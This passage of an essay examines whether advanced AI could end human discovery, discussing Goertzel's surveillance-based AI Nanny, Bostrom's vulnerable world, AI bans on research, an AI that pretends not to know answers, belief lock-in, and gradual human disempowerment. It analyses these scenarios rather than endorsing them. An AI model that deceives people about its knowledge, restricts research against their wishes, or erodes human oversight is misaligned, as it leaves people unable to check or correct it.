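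The longer machines do the research, the more a person has to learn before finding anything new, so the number of discoveries within human reach could well keep shrinking. People who revived science after 3,000 years might spend their whole lives catching up.

Human understanding doesn't face the same obstacle, because people can understand more than their parents did even if a machine is a thousand years ahead of them. It would stop growing permanently only if people everywhere remained uninterested for as long as humanity lasted, or if something prevented the interested ones from learning.

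## An AI that limits research on purpose

A benevolent AI could deliberately hold back discovery, even when people want to learn, because some knowledge is dangerous or because people would rather find the answers themselves. In the cases so far, the AI did whatever research people wanted, and any stall was a side effect. Deliberate limits are the most direct route to a halt of all discovery, because nobody has to lose skill or interest first.

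### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worries that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He thinks people can't stop technology from advancing and don't yet know how to make the *Singularity*, in which machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world, go well. He therefore suggests building a less powerful AI to keep order while people work that out.

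This "AI Nanny" would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would control a worldwide surveillance system and a great many robots, and its designers would give it goals such as these:

- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- Avoid changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
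- Avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- Listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.
- Cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would limit only some research, and medicine would presumably flourish. At the end, it would hand power to another machine, not back to human governments. Goertzel hopes people would know by then what kind of machine they wanted. But the research they would need to work this out is also the research most likely to threaten the Nanny, so the Nanny would have to supervise that research without stopping it.

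Goertzel admits that the 200-year figure is somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he thinks they could wait quite happily because nobody would be dying in the meantime. If they had not solved it after 200, they could launch the Nanny again. He replies only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo it.

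He does not want a permanent limit, and his argument assumes that even a very long one would be undesirable. But his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

According to the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligent AI safe. If they are right, people who could build a safe Nanny would have little need for it to protect them from other AI, though they might still want protection from other discoveries.

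### Discoveries that could destroy civilisation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose anyone could instead have made one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if almost everybody behaved well, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for money or to see what would happen.

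Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is much better governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

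An AI that blocked all research would prevent anyone from drawing a black ball. Bostrom rejects this remedy because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, since making nuclear power slightly cheaper is not worth making bombs easier to build. He thinks more general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance, which would make it safe to continue research.

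That protection also risks stagnation, because a system that can catch anyone building a bomb in a kitchen can also catch anyone doing unlicensed chemistry there. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Such a government would resemble the stable global regime in his earlier example of plateauing.

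The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that giving a global government the power to block dangerous technology would probably increase existential risk overall. In a discussion below the essay, its author acknowledges that Bostrom offers only one reason for such a government, not an overall verdict. Their disagreement depends on whether a black ball is more likely than a lasting tyranny, and nobody has a good estimate of either. An aligned AI might make tyranny less likely by refusing to help a tyrant, but only if it served the interests of people in general. If it followed a government's current requests, it would make the tyranny more secure.

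### How a temporary limit could become permanent

Suppose a benevolent AI bans a branch of biology until it is safe to resume. It estimates that lifting the ban would carry a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, and reasonably considers that too high. Unless something reduces the risk, it will reach the same conclusion every time it reviews the ban. But the banned research might be the only way to learn how to reduce the risk.

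At first, biologists who had worked in the field could dispute the estimate. After they died, people would have textbooks but no practical experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect a similar loss of knowledge about nuclear weapons if everyone stops designing them. Anyone who wanted to know whether the ban was still necessary would have to ask the AI that imposed it. The AI might answer honestly and still be wrong, and nobody could tell.

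Goertzel's safeguards would help less than they seem to. If 55% of people wanted the research to resume, they would probably not be the "strong majority" needed to restrain the Nanny. Later generations, having grown up in comfort without the research, might not want it to resume. A fixed end date would prevent the Nanny from extending its rule indefinitely, but it would also end the protection whether or not the danger had passed. If people were still frightened in the 199th year, they would probably relaunch the Nanny, and their descendants might do the same.

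A defender of the AI can reply that these faults come from bad design. An AI aligned with people's considered interests would allow for its own mistakes and for the value people place on governing themselves, so it would ban as little as possible and let the ban expire unless people renewed it. It would also keep human specialists working in secure laboratories so that somebody could always challenge its estimates. Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard for surveillance systems, which would work only if several independent parties gave permission.

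This reply is convincing for most dangerous research. Governments already restrict work on certain viruses without stopping the rest of biology. But the reply is weakest for the discoveries that most need a ban. In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. An AI would have the same problem. It could explain its reasons to a few trusted specialists, but everyone else would have to accept the ban without knowing why.

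Some bans would also be hard to keep narrow. To keep the easy bomb secret, Bostrom's imagined government would have to close every university physics department, and he expects the secret to get out anyway. An AI with better surveillance might succeed, but it would have to end most human physics research. It could perhaps continue the research itself in secret. Humans would then stop making and understanding new discoveries in physics, while the AI's own knowledge kept growing.

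### Saving mysteries for later

An AI could also leave harmless questions unanswered so that people had something to discover. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that "ignorance might become a scarce commodity" and that if people come to live extremely long lives, they may not want to learn the answers to all the great mysteries at once. They could spread the answers out over hundreds or thousands of years.

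Bostrom contrasts the eternal questions of philosophy with questions for which it matters whether people get the answer now or in a few hundred years. How to cure cancer is clearly one of the urgent questions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he also notes that anyone who cares about people now alive must take into account those who die of ageing while technology is delayed.

An exception for cures is hard to apply because basic research often has uses that nobody expected. The AI can identify these uses in advance only if it has already solved the problem. If it solves the problem and keeps the solution secret, it can check whether a cure would follow, but a person who later finds the solution won't be the first. If it leaves the problem unsolved, a person can still be first, but a cure might go undiscovered for centuries.

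A rediscovery can still be worth a lot, as Gowers found when he tried Fermat's Last Theorem as a child. Someone who works out an answer the AI has hidden gets the understanding, the skill and much of the excitement, but not the knowledge that she has discovered something new. A scientist who cares mainly about contributing new knowledge might feel that the AI had set her an elaborate exercise.

A researcher could reasonably be angry if an AI didn't tell her that it already knew the answer she was looking for. An AI that says "I know the answer, and I'll tell you if you ask" withholds information but doesn't deceive anyone. If it pretends not to know, it lies to her about what she is doing with her life. Perhaps many people would work harder if they believed the lie, but they could hardly have agreed to an arrangement that works only as long as they don't know about it.

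One person can easily consent to limits on what an AI tells her. A physicist, for example, can ask it not to reveal the solution to a problem she wants to solve herself. People may well want such limits. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom discusses "artificial purpose", in which people adopt arbitrary goals and constraints to give their lives structure, somewhat as they do in video games.

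Keeping a question open for everybody is much harder. If 99% of people want to leave a problem unsolved and one person asks for the answer, an AI aligned with her present request will tell her, and she can publish it. To keep the problem unsolved, the AI must refuse her or stop her from telling others. That would be paternalistic if the AI did it for her own good, and otherwise it would sacrifice her curiosity for other people's enjoyment. A regulator who capped the accuracy of AI advice would impose a similar sacrifice, though a patient who got a worse diagnosis would lose far more than someone who had to wait for a theorem. Children born later would not have consented to either policy.

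Even if an AI left every original discovery to humans, there would not be enough for everyone. If ten billion people each lived for a thousand years and wanted to make one original discovery per century, they would need a hundred billion discoveries. It would be more practical for people to avoid hearing the answers to questions they want to work out for themselves, because ten billion people can each solve the same problem. The AI could still give the answer to anyone who asked.

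### Beliefs that AI feeds back to its users

An AI could also hold back discovery without anyone intending it. Developers train language models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. The models then influence what people believe, and those beliefs shape the training data for the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could fix a population in false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift.

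In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement, with some random error, and hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's current beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then combines these overconfident beliefs into its next estimate.

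Whether the loop does lasting harm depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. If *N* is the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's, the group settles on a false value when

(*N* − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of 0.2. The people's opinions then have a combined weight of 100 × 0.2 = 20 in the AI's opinion, and each person counts the result at 0.2 × 20 = 4. The shared opinion becomes four times as heavy with every round trip. After ten round trips, everyone's first measurements together count for more than a million times as much as a person's newest one, so new evidence makes almost no difference. If both weights were 0.05, the shared opinion would keep only a quarter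 of its weight with each round trip, and the group would eventually find the truth.

A "false" belief in this model can be close to the truth. In the example with weights of 0.2, the group effectively averages a few hundred early measurements, so its final error would typically be less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, but the estimate never improves after that. The model also assumes that errors are independent. If everyone's early measurements were wrong in the same direction, as doctors' early ideas about scurvy were, the final error could be much larger.

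Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents converged on a view near one end of the range. However, the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

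For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They sorted the ideas in people's messages into a tree, with similar ideas on neighbouring branches, and measured how far apart the ideas were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The variety of these ideas fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo.

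They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at a switch would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

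Even if the updates had a real effect, that would not establish a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human writing. Any of these differences could change what people talk about. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments. Their data also contain little about science. They suggest science could develop its own loop if researchers and reviewers both relied on language models, but they did not test this.

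They also point out that AI can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion, and that people check facts. Both should weaken the loop. An AI that runs an experiment or submits a proof to a checker can learn that everyone was wrong, including its own earlier versions. Lock-in is therefore a greater danger in subjects where such tests are slow or impossible, especially ethics. Lock-in could also affect which scientific questions people consider worth testing.

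### Which of these would be permanent stagnation

The clearest case of permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense is a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. People living under it could be healthy, rich and very long-lived, but they would never reach technological maturity, because that would presumably require machines more capable than the Nanny allows. A permanent ban on one kind of bomb would not cause this stagnation if people could reach technological maturity without that bomb. An AI that saved philosophical puzzles for people to solve would not cause it either, as long as the AI answered every question with a practical use.

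Lock-in would cause permanent stagnation only if a false belief blocked some essential technology and no experiment ever exposed the mistake. A more likely danger is that people would reach technological maturity with bad values they could no longer question, an outcome called a flawed realisation.

Permanent stagnation under a Nanny AI could be the right choice if the alternative were extinction. Both are existential catastrophes, but people under the Nanny AI would survive and might live very well. The research ban would be justified, though, only if the AI were right that no safer route to technological maturity existed. After a few centuries without the research, people could not check this independently.

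## An oracle that answers every scientific question

A Nanny AI would keep people from finding things out. Ordinary people could also stop doing research without anyone forbidding it, even while research flourishes.

Ted Chiang's *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. It describes "metahumans", who received a gene therapy as embryos and grew up far more intelligent than anyone else. They share their findings by a form of neural transfer that an unaltered brain cannot use.

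Human scientists now interpret metahuman science instead. Some decipher badly translated papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old work. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A few watch a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a metahuman neutrino detector that no human understands.

Critics in the story compare this to learning to smelt bronze when steel tools are already available. The editor replies that humans are not competing with metahumans for a living, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. The editor adds that human scientists might discover something metahumans never think to look for, such as a therapy that would let people gradually raise their own intelligence to a metahuman's, and that this possibility alone justifies human research.

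This reason is weaker if the superior mind is an aligned AI. An AI aligned with people's considered interests would look for such a therapy without being asked, while one aligned with their present requests would look only if somebody thought to ask. Thinking to ask takes much less scientific knowledge than doing the research, but people who knew nothing about brains might never imagine the therapy.

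Human discovery has almost ended in Chiang's world, but human understanding is still growing a little. *Science as Hermeneutics*, by a theoretical physicist, describes similar work in present-day physics. Researchers use a slow method to calculate how particles collide, then search the resulting formulas for patterns that were already there but unnoticed, and that suggest a shortcut.

### When people can check a result but not explain it

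Scientists sometimes fail to interpret what an AI has found. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe AI programs from Krenn's laboratory that design physics experiments. In 2017, the laboratory learned a new way of entangling particles of light from one of these programs. Working out the physics of such a design usually takes weeks. More recently, the programs designed over a dozen gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space. In theory, these are more sensitive than existing designs, which hundreds of researchers developed over decades. After studying the new designs for half a year, Krenn and his colleagues could calculate what they would do but could not explain why they worked.

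Krenn and Champion use a definition of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By this definition, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. An engineer who understands a bridge can say roughly what will happen if someone removes a beam. Krenn's team know that the detector designs should work, but apparently don't understand them in this sense. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that people will commonly be able to verify machines' discoveries before they can understand them.

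How a machine presents its results can make a big difference to whether people understand them. In 2021, Krenn's laboratory introduced Theseus, a program that represents experiments as simple graphs and removes everything unnecessary. People can usually understand its solutions at once and apply the ideas elsewhere. Krenn and Champion want developers to go further and build a "Teacher AI" that explains discoveries, answers questions and sets exercises. But they also ask what would motivate scientists who had become passive students.

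*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that people who need AI to explain theories as well as generate them may have no obvious way out of their dependence. This is too pessimistic about good teaching, since a student who has really learned an idea can use it without her teacher. The danger is that an explanation might only make her feel she understands. An examiner could test this by giving her a new problem to solve without the AI.

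### Why people should still do science

Heidari and Mohseni deliberately make their case harder by assuming that AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. They therefore cannot defend human science by pointing to the mistakes of current models, so their argument will still apply when the models improve.

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding. People can acquire knowledge by believing a reliable source, but to understand something they have to grasp it themselves. "Durable" means that each new generation of researchers gains this understanding. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities: *comprehension* (explaining a claim), *critical assessment* (challenging it) and *capability retention* (carrying on without a particular AI).

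Their first reason for caring about this is that understanding is valuable in itself. The second is that people who understand a system can foresee, diagnose and correct its failures. An AI that has been right so far may be wrong in a new field, or may not be pursuing human goals, so people need a way to check it that does not depend entirely on the AI. The third reason is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they need to understand something before they can contest it.

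The instrumental reason applies poorly to an oracle that is always right, because there would be no errors to correct. But people would know only that it had been right so far, and they would still be helpless if it stopped working.

### The test applied to lithium

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from this aim for giving a research task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human life.

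Lithium is an example of what the test would permit. Doctors use it to treat bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and depression. Belmaker (2025) says in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* that its mechanism is still unproven. The psychiatrist John Cade first tried it on about a dozen manic patients because of a theory about uric acid that turned out to be completely false.

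Cardiologists later recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and many died of lithium poisoning. Lithium returned to psychiatry partly because Mogens Schou found, first in dogs, that it was safe if its level in the blood stayed within a certain range. A new instrument had made that level easy to measure. Doctors could recognise and control the danger but could not explain how lithium worked, so they had a good deal of critical assessment and capability with very little comprehension.

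If an AI had proposed lithium instead of Cade, Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations would divide the work roughly like this:

| Task | What AI may do |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether bipolar disorder should be a priority | Make suggestions, while people decide |
| Thinking of lithium as a treatment | Propose it, if a named researcher chooses to pursue it and can say why |
| Designing the trial | Suggest designs, if the researchers understand the one they adopt |
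| Checking the calculations | Nearly all of it, if the researchers understand the work |
| Deciding what the results mean | Offer other interpretations, while a named author answers for the conclusion |

Beginners would work without AI on tasks that build skill until they were competent. Because such rules are hard to enforce, Heidari and Mohseni would mostly test whether people can defend their work without AI in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. A student who secretly used AI but still learned the subject would rightly pass.

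Once trials showed that lithium worked, doctors could prescribe it. The finding would enter the scientific record as verified but not understood, and any later paper that relied on it would have to mention this. Funders would pay researchers to look for explanations of such findings, giving priority to those that many other findings depend on or whose failure would do the most harm.

Such labels would be useful and easy to add, but two categories are too few. Doctors know lithium's safe range, its side effects and several alternatives to it. They might know nothing about an oracle's new drug except that it had passed a trial. Both drugs would be labelled "verified", although doctors would be much better able to notice a problem with lithium. A separate label for each of the three abilities would be more informative.

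### The cost of slower cures

If AI could cure a disease years sooner by working without people who understand the research, insisting on human involvement would lead to more deaths. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the similar possibility that AI systems might communicate in mathematics they cannot explain to humans, and that trying to understand it would only slow progress. But the paper favours explainable AI, partly because people find it hard to supervise or falsify a model that predicts without explaining.

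Heidari and Mohseni's best reply is that their test determines what counts as understood, not which treatments people may use. Patients would get an AI's drug as soon as trials showed it worked, and researchers could look for the explanation afterwards. No patient would get a worse drug for the sake of human knowledge, so this is far milder than the policy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate.

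As Heidari and Mohseni admit, money spent on explaining one cure still can't be spent on finding the next. Suppose a tenth of the research budget goes to maintaining human understanding, and this slows research by a tenth. A cure that would have taken 20 years then takes about 22.2. If the disease kills 500,000 people a year, about 1.1 million more people die of it.

That is a terrible loss to accept for a benefit as uncertain as keeping science understandable. It would be worth accepting if it substantially reduced the risk of a permanent disaster, but a smaller budget might preserve nearly as much understanding. Countries could also take the money from something other than medical research. Heidari and Mohseni establish that human understanding is worth paying for, but they do not estimate how much people need.

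For emergencies, they propose an "urgent-need track", in which AI could carry out even the investigation and interpretation without anyone understanding them. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to approve the exception democratically. Researchers would disclose the exception and prioritize the results for later study. People would still decide which questions to pursue and what the findings meant for them.

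The exception seems right for a new pandemic, but it is harder to limit for cancer, which is an emergency for every patient and will still be one next year. If most of medicine qualified, researchers would keep postponing understanding to deal with the next urgent disease. A fixed time limit on each exception might help, though voters would be tempted to renew the exception when it expired.

### Whether AI is just another expert

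Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque AI much as they have always relied on people who know things they don't, provided somebody has properly established its reliability. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a more demanding view, held by many philosophers, that collaborative science depends on trust between people who can be held accountable for what they do. On this view, an AI that nobody understands leaves a gap in that trust.

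Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but not for understanding. When a physicist relies on a chemist, at least the chemist understands the chemistry, and other people can question her. If an AI's result is beyond everyone, there is no human expert to question.

Ortmann is right that scientists can sensibly use AlphaFold2 without understanding how it works internally. But his argument also requires that trustworthy researchers have tested it adequately. Those researchers need to know what a good test looks like, and someone has to be able to run it. His view therefore gives people a reason to preserve critical assessment and capability, even if they can do without comprehension. In the oracle's world, fewer people learn these skills in each generation, so the evidence that the oracle is reliable comes increasingly from old tests.

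Someone might also suggest that AI systems able to explain and criticise claims should be admitted to the scientific community, and that their understanding should count. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this still would not be *human* understanding, and that people could not use it to contest claims unless they acquired it themselves. They are open to giving future AI systems some standing in the community, although current ones cannot be held responsible as human members can.

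The reply works if the aim is to keep people in charge of their own society. It is much less persuasive as an account of what science is for, because it makes "human" part of the definition without arguing for it. Someone who wants the universe to be understood by any kind of mind has no reason to accept that definition. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't support the reply either, since it covers all Earth-originating intelligent life.

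A further objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in such cases the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the people who wrote the software. They point out that even with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, people understood the overall strategy. AI, however, can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding, and can also take over the checking that would have exposed the loss.

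This is a real difference between AI and ordinary specialisation, but whole communities have lost knowledge before, as the navy did with scurvy. A rule against every such loss would also be too strict. If AI tutors helped a million more people understand genetics while the last expert on some old laboratory technique retired, human understanding would have grown overall. Heidari and Mohseni can allow for this, because they treat understanding as a matter of degree and ask whether a practice moves the community towards or away from it.

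### Who chooses the questions

An AI that understood human values perfectly could choose better research questions than today's funders, who rarely consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome its suggestions but leave the final choice to people. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. Similarly, people partly work out what they value by arguing about it.

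The comparison is convincing for large choices, such as whether to extend human life indefinitely. It is less convincing for the thousands of smaller choices that make up a research programme, and Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can delegate many of those. A harder problem is that people could keep the final say while losing the knowledge to use it well. For example, they could vote for more research on dementia without knowing whether the proposed research was sensible. The AI could explain the options, but even an honest explanation would strongly influence the vote.

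Heidari and Mohseni concede that the instrumental reason for human science would weigh less if people solved alignment and could verify that they had. Their other two reasons would be unaffected, but the instrumental reason is the most likely to persuade somebody who cares mainly about health and safety.

This concession holds only while people can verify that the AI is aligned. Suppose a generation of excellent scientists proves that an AI is aligned, but their great-grandchildren know no science and have only the old proof to rely on. By then, the AI has designed several successors, and nobody can repeat the check on the latest one. People could safely give up most human science only if they kept enough of it to confirm that this was still safe. They would mainly need experts on AI, and could perhaps give up fields such as soil chemistry.

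### From lost science to lost control

The loss of science could also contribute to a larger catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these systems need people. A government needs workers, who pay taxes, and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, every government could be in that position.

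Kulveit and colleagues mention research only in passing, but their argument applies well to it. Countries pay for education partly because they need skilled workers. If machines did the skilled work, a government would have less reason to fund chemistry degrees, and fewer citizens could judge whether an AI's rules on pesticides were sound. Officials who doubted the rules would have to ask another AI. Citizens could still vote, and might be richer than ever, while steadily losing influence over what happened. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, as distinct from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people could struggle to meet even their basic needs.

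According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Losing science would contribute mainly to the second condition. Suppose AI systems run the world's farms, and a subtle error slowly ruins the soil. Human soil scientists could find the error, or at least run the farms another way. Without such scientists, people would learn of the problem when harvests failed, and could only ask the systems that had missed it.

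To guard against this, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be easy for humans to understand in areas such as law and science. They acknowledge that limiting AI often means giving up something valuable, which gives companies and countries an incentive to evade the limits. A country that waited for its scientists to understand each result would probably fall behind one that didn't.

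The main criticism of the gradual disempowerment argument is that it implicitly depends on AI being misaligned. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that human labour could lose its value, but says people would still own the machines and could tax the income from them. He also argues that the leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems what was likely to happen, and would be unlikely to ignore a warning that they were about to lose control. He therefore thinks the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that a disaster in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either of these.

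Davidson adds that people could use AI to help them respond to a gradual problem as it emerged. He also thinks handing decisions to an aligned AI might be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone could lose control without noticing. It is less reassuring about science, because it relies on powerful people protecting their own power. A president has an obvious interest in remaining president, but no comparable interest in whether anyone understands chemistry. If AI scientists served her well, she could let human science disappear without losing anything she cared about.

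People also need to be able to tell a truthful AI from a merely reassuring one. In the most plausible version of the threat Davidson can construct, people come to prefer AI systems that play down bad news, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that these systems reason badly about the future. A population with no scientific training would presumably ignore such studies even more easily.

Still, people could lose science without losing control, and they could be safe despite their ignorance if AI stayed truthful and continued to serve their considered interests. Something else would have to go wrong, which might happen over a very long time. If the chance of a serious failure were one in a thousand per century, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 10,000 years and 63% over 100,000 years. Each failure might be only a setback if people could diagnose and replace the system,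 but otherwise they might never recover from the first.

Several independent AI systems that check and repair one another might reduce this risk more than human scientists could. Human scientists would matter most if all the systems shared the same flaw, which is quite possible if they designed one another.

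## Whether losing human discovery would be a drastic loss

If AI systems stay truthful, repair one another and serve people's considered interests for as long as there are people, nobody will need human scientists as a safeguard. The end of human discovery could then be a catastrophe only if discovery by humans is very valuable in itself.

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a "solved world" in which human effort no longer serves any practical purpose and people can reshape their own minds and bodies. Disease and poverty are gone, and machines have discovered, or soon will discover, everything worth discovering.

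### Science in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. As Chace explains in a review of the book, *shallow redundancy* means that machines do every paid job better and more cheaply, which leaves people free to garden, paint or study. *Deep redundancy* means that machines also remove the point of much of what people do unpaid. For example, Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, writes that tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she sleeps, and an AI could put new knowledge into her brain without study.

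Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* argues that many activities we consider valuable in themselves are partly means to something else, and lose their appeal once they no longer help anyone. Science is probably like this for many scientists. A biologist may love her laboratory work partly because it might cure somebody.

Bostrom also expects important discoveries to run out. A critical review on steve.blog (2024) quotes his forecast that the world will be most interesting around the time superintelligence arrives. It might stay that interesting for about a decade, then become duller than even the stagnant periods of human history, because machines may already have found what matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the remaining science as the kind that needs a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way.

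Some readers doubt that science can end. steve.blog argues that the number of possible ideas keeps growing because every idea combines earlier ones, and Chace argues that every solved problem has so far revealed several new ones. They may well be right, but important ideas might still run out. An endless supply of ideas also would not give people back their role in discovering them. Bostrom allows that people might never run out of changing patterns to study, but points out that other minds would find those patterns far more efficiently.

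Whether science has an end makes a big difference to how much people stand to lose. Suppose that it does, that people would have taken 10,000 years to reach it by themselves, and that civilisation lasts a billion years. Human discovery would then have filled only 0.001% of that time. An AI that finishes science in twenty years takes those 10,000 years away, but every later generation would have had nothing left to discover anyway. If science has no end, an AI that does all of it takes discovery away from everyone who will ever live. So people who think science is endless have more reason than Bostrom to fear losing it. (He could still think the loss was large if having worked out the universe for themselves would be a source of pride to people for the whole billion years.)

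A life can be interesting without any contribution to science. According to a reader's *New Book Summary*, Bostrom thinks interestingness depends on scale. A chemist today adds almost nothing to the interest of the universe as a whole, and the same would be true of any of her descendants. But one person can add a great deal to the interest of a family or a town.

People in a solved world could also edit their minds so that they never felt bored, but as Chace points out, their lives could still be boring. Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is perfectly content, yet most readers think something is missing from his life. If they are right, a world without human science could be missing something even if everyone in it is content.

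### What could take its place

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Bostrom describes what could make up a good life in a solved world. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks intellectuals underrate, and then has people take that pleasure in something, such as a beautiful thing or a truth they understand. Next he adds activities with artificial purposes. Golfers, for instance, could carry the ball to the hole but choose to use a club. A physicist could likewise try to derive relativity using only what people knew in 1905, with no help from an AI.

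Other people can provide more natural purposes. If someone's friend wants her, rather than a machine, to explain relativity, she has a reason to learn it that no AI can take over. Traditions can also provide such purposes, since robots that performed a community's rituals would not be continuing its tradition. Bostrom also thinks that urgent needs now keep us from noticing many subtler values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. A society with no diseases to cure might come to care a good deal about continuing to do experiments because its ancestors did them.

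In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines a utopia in which computers hold the answer to every scientific question. A man called Seeker still wants to do research, and he can work on a problem without looking up the answer. Suits defines playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, so he counts this research as a game, like doing a crossword. John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that a life of games could still be very good, because players develop skills, make friends and achieve difficult things even when the goal itself is trivial.

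But at the end of Suits's book, the hero has a vision in which Seeker and others like him decide that a life of mere games is not worth living. They convince themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, turn the public against the computers and ban them. In time, everybody believes the research is necessary for survival. This is fiction, but Lee Sedol did give up Go because being the best human player was not enough for him. Plenty of other players carried on, so challenges people choose for themselves would probably satisfy many but leave some of the most ambitious unhappy.

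Astral Codex Ten suggests that even sport might not survive, because weightlifting would lose its suspense if a computer could tell from a person's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years. Puzzles seem safer, because a student would still be surprised by a solution even if an AI had predicted to the minute when she would find it.

### Whether an AI's discoveries count as humanity's

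Bostrom includes intelligent machines from Earth in "humanity", so their discoveries can count as humanity's progress. A solved world could therefore be an existential catastrophe only if it were what he calls a "flawed realisation", which depends on how much value has been lost.

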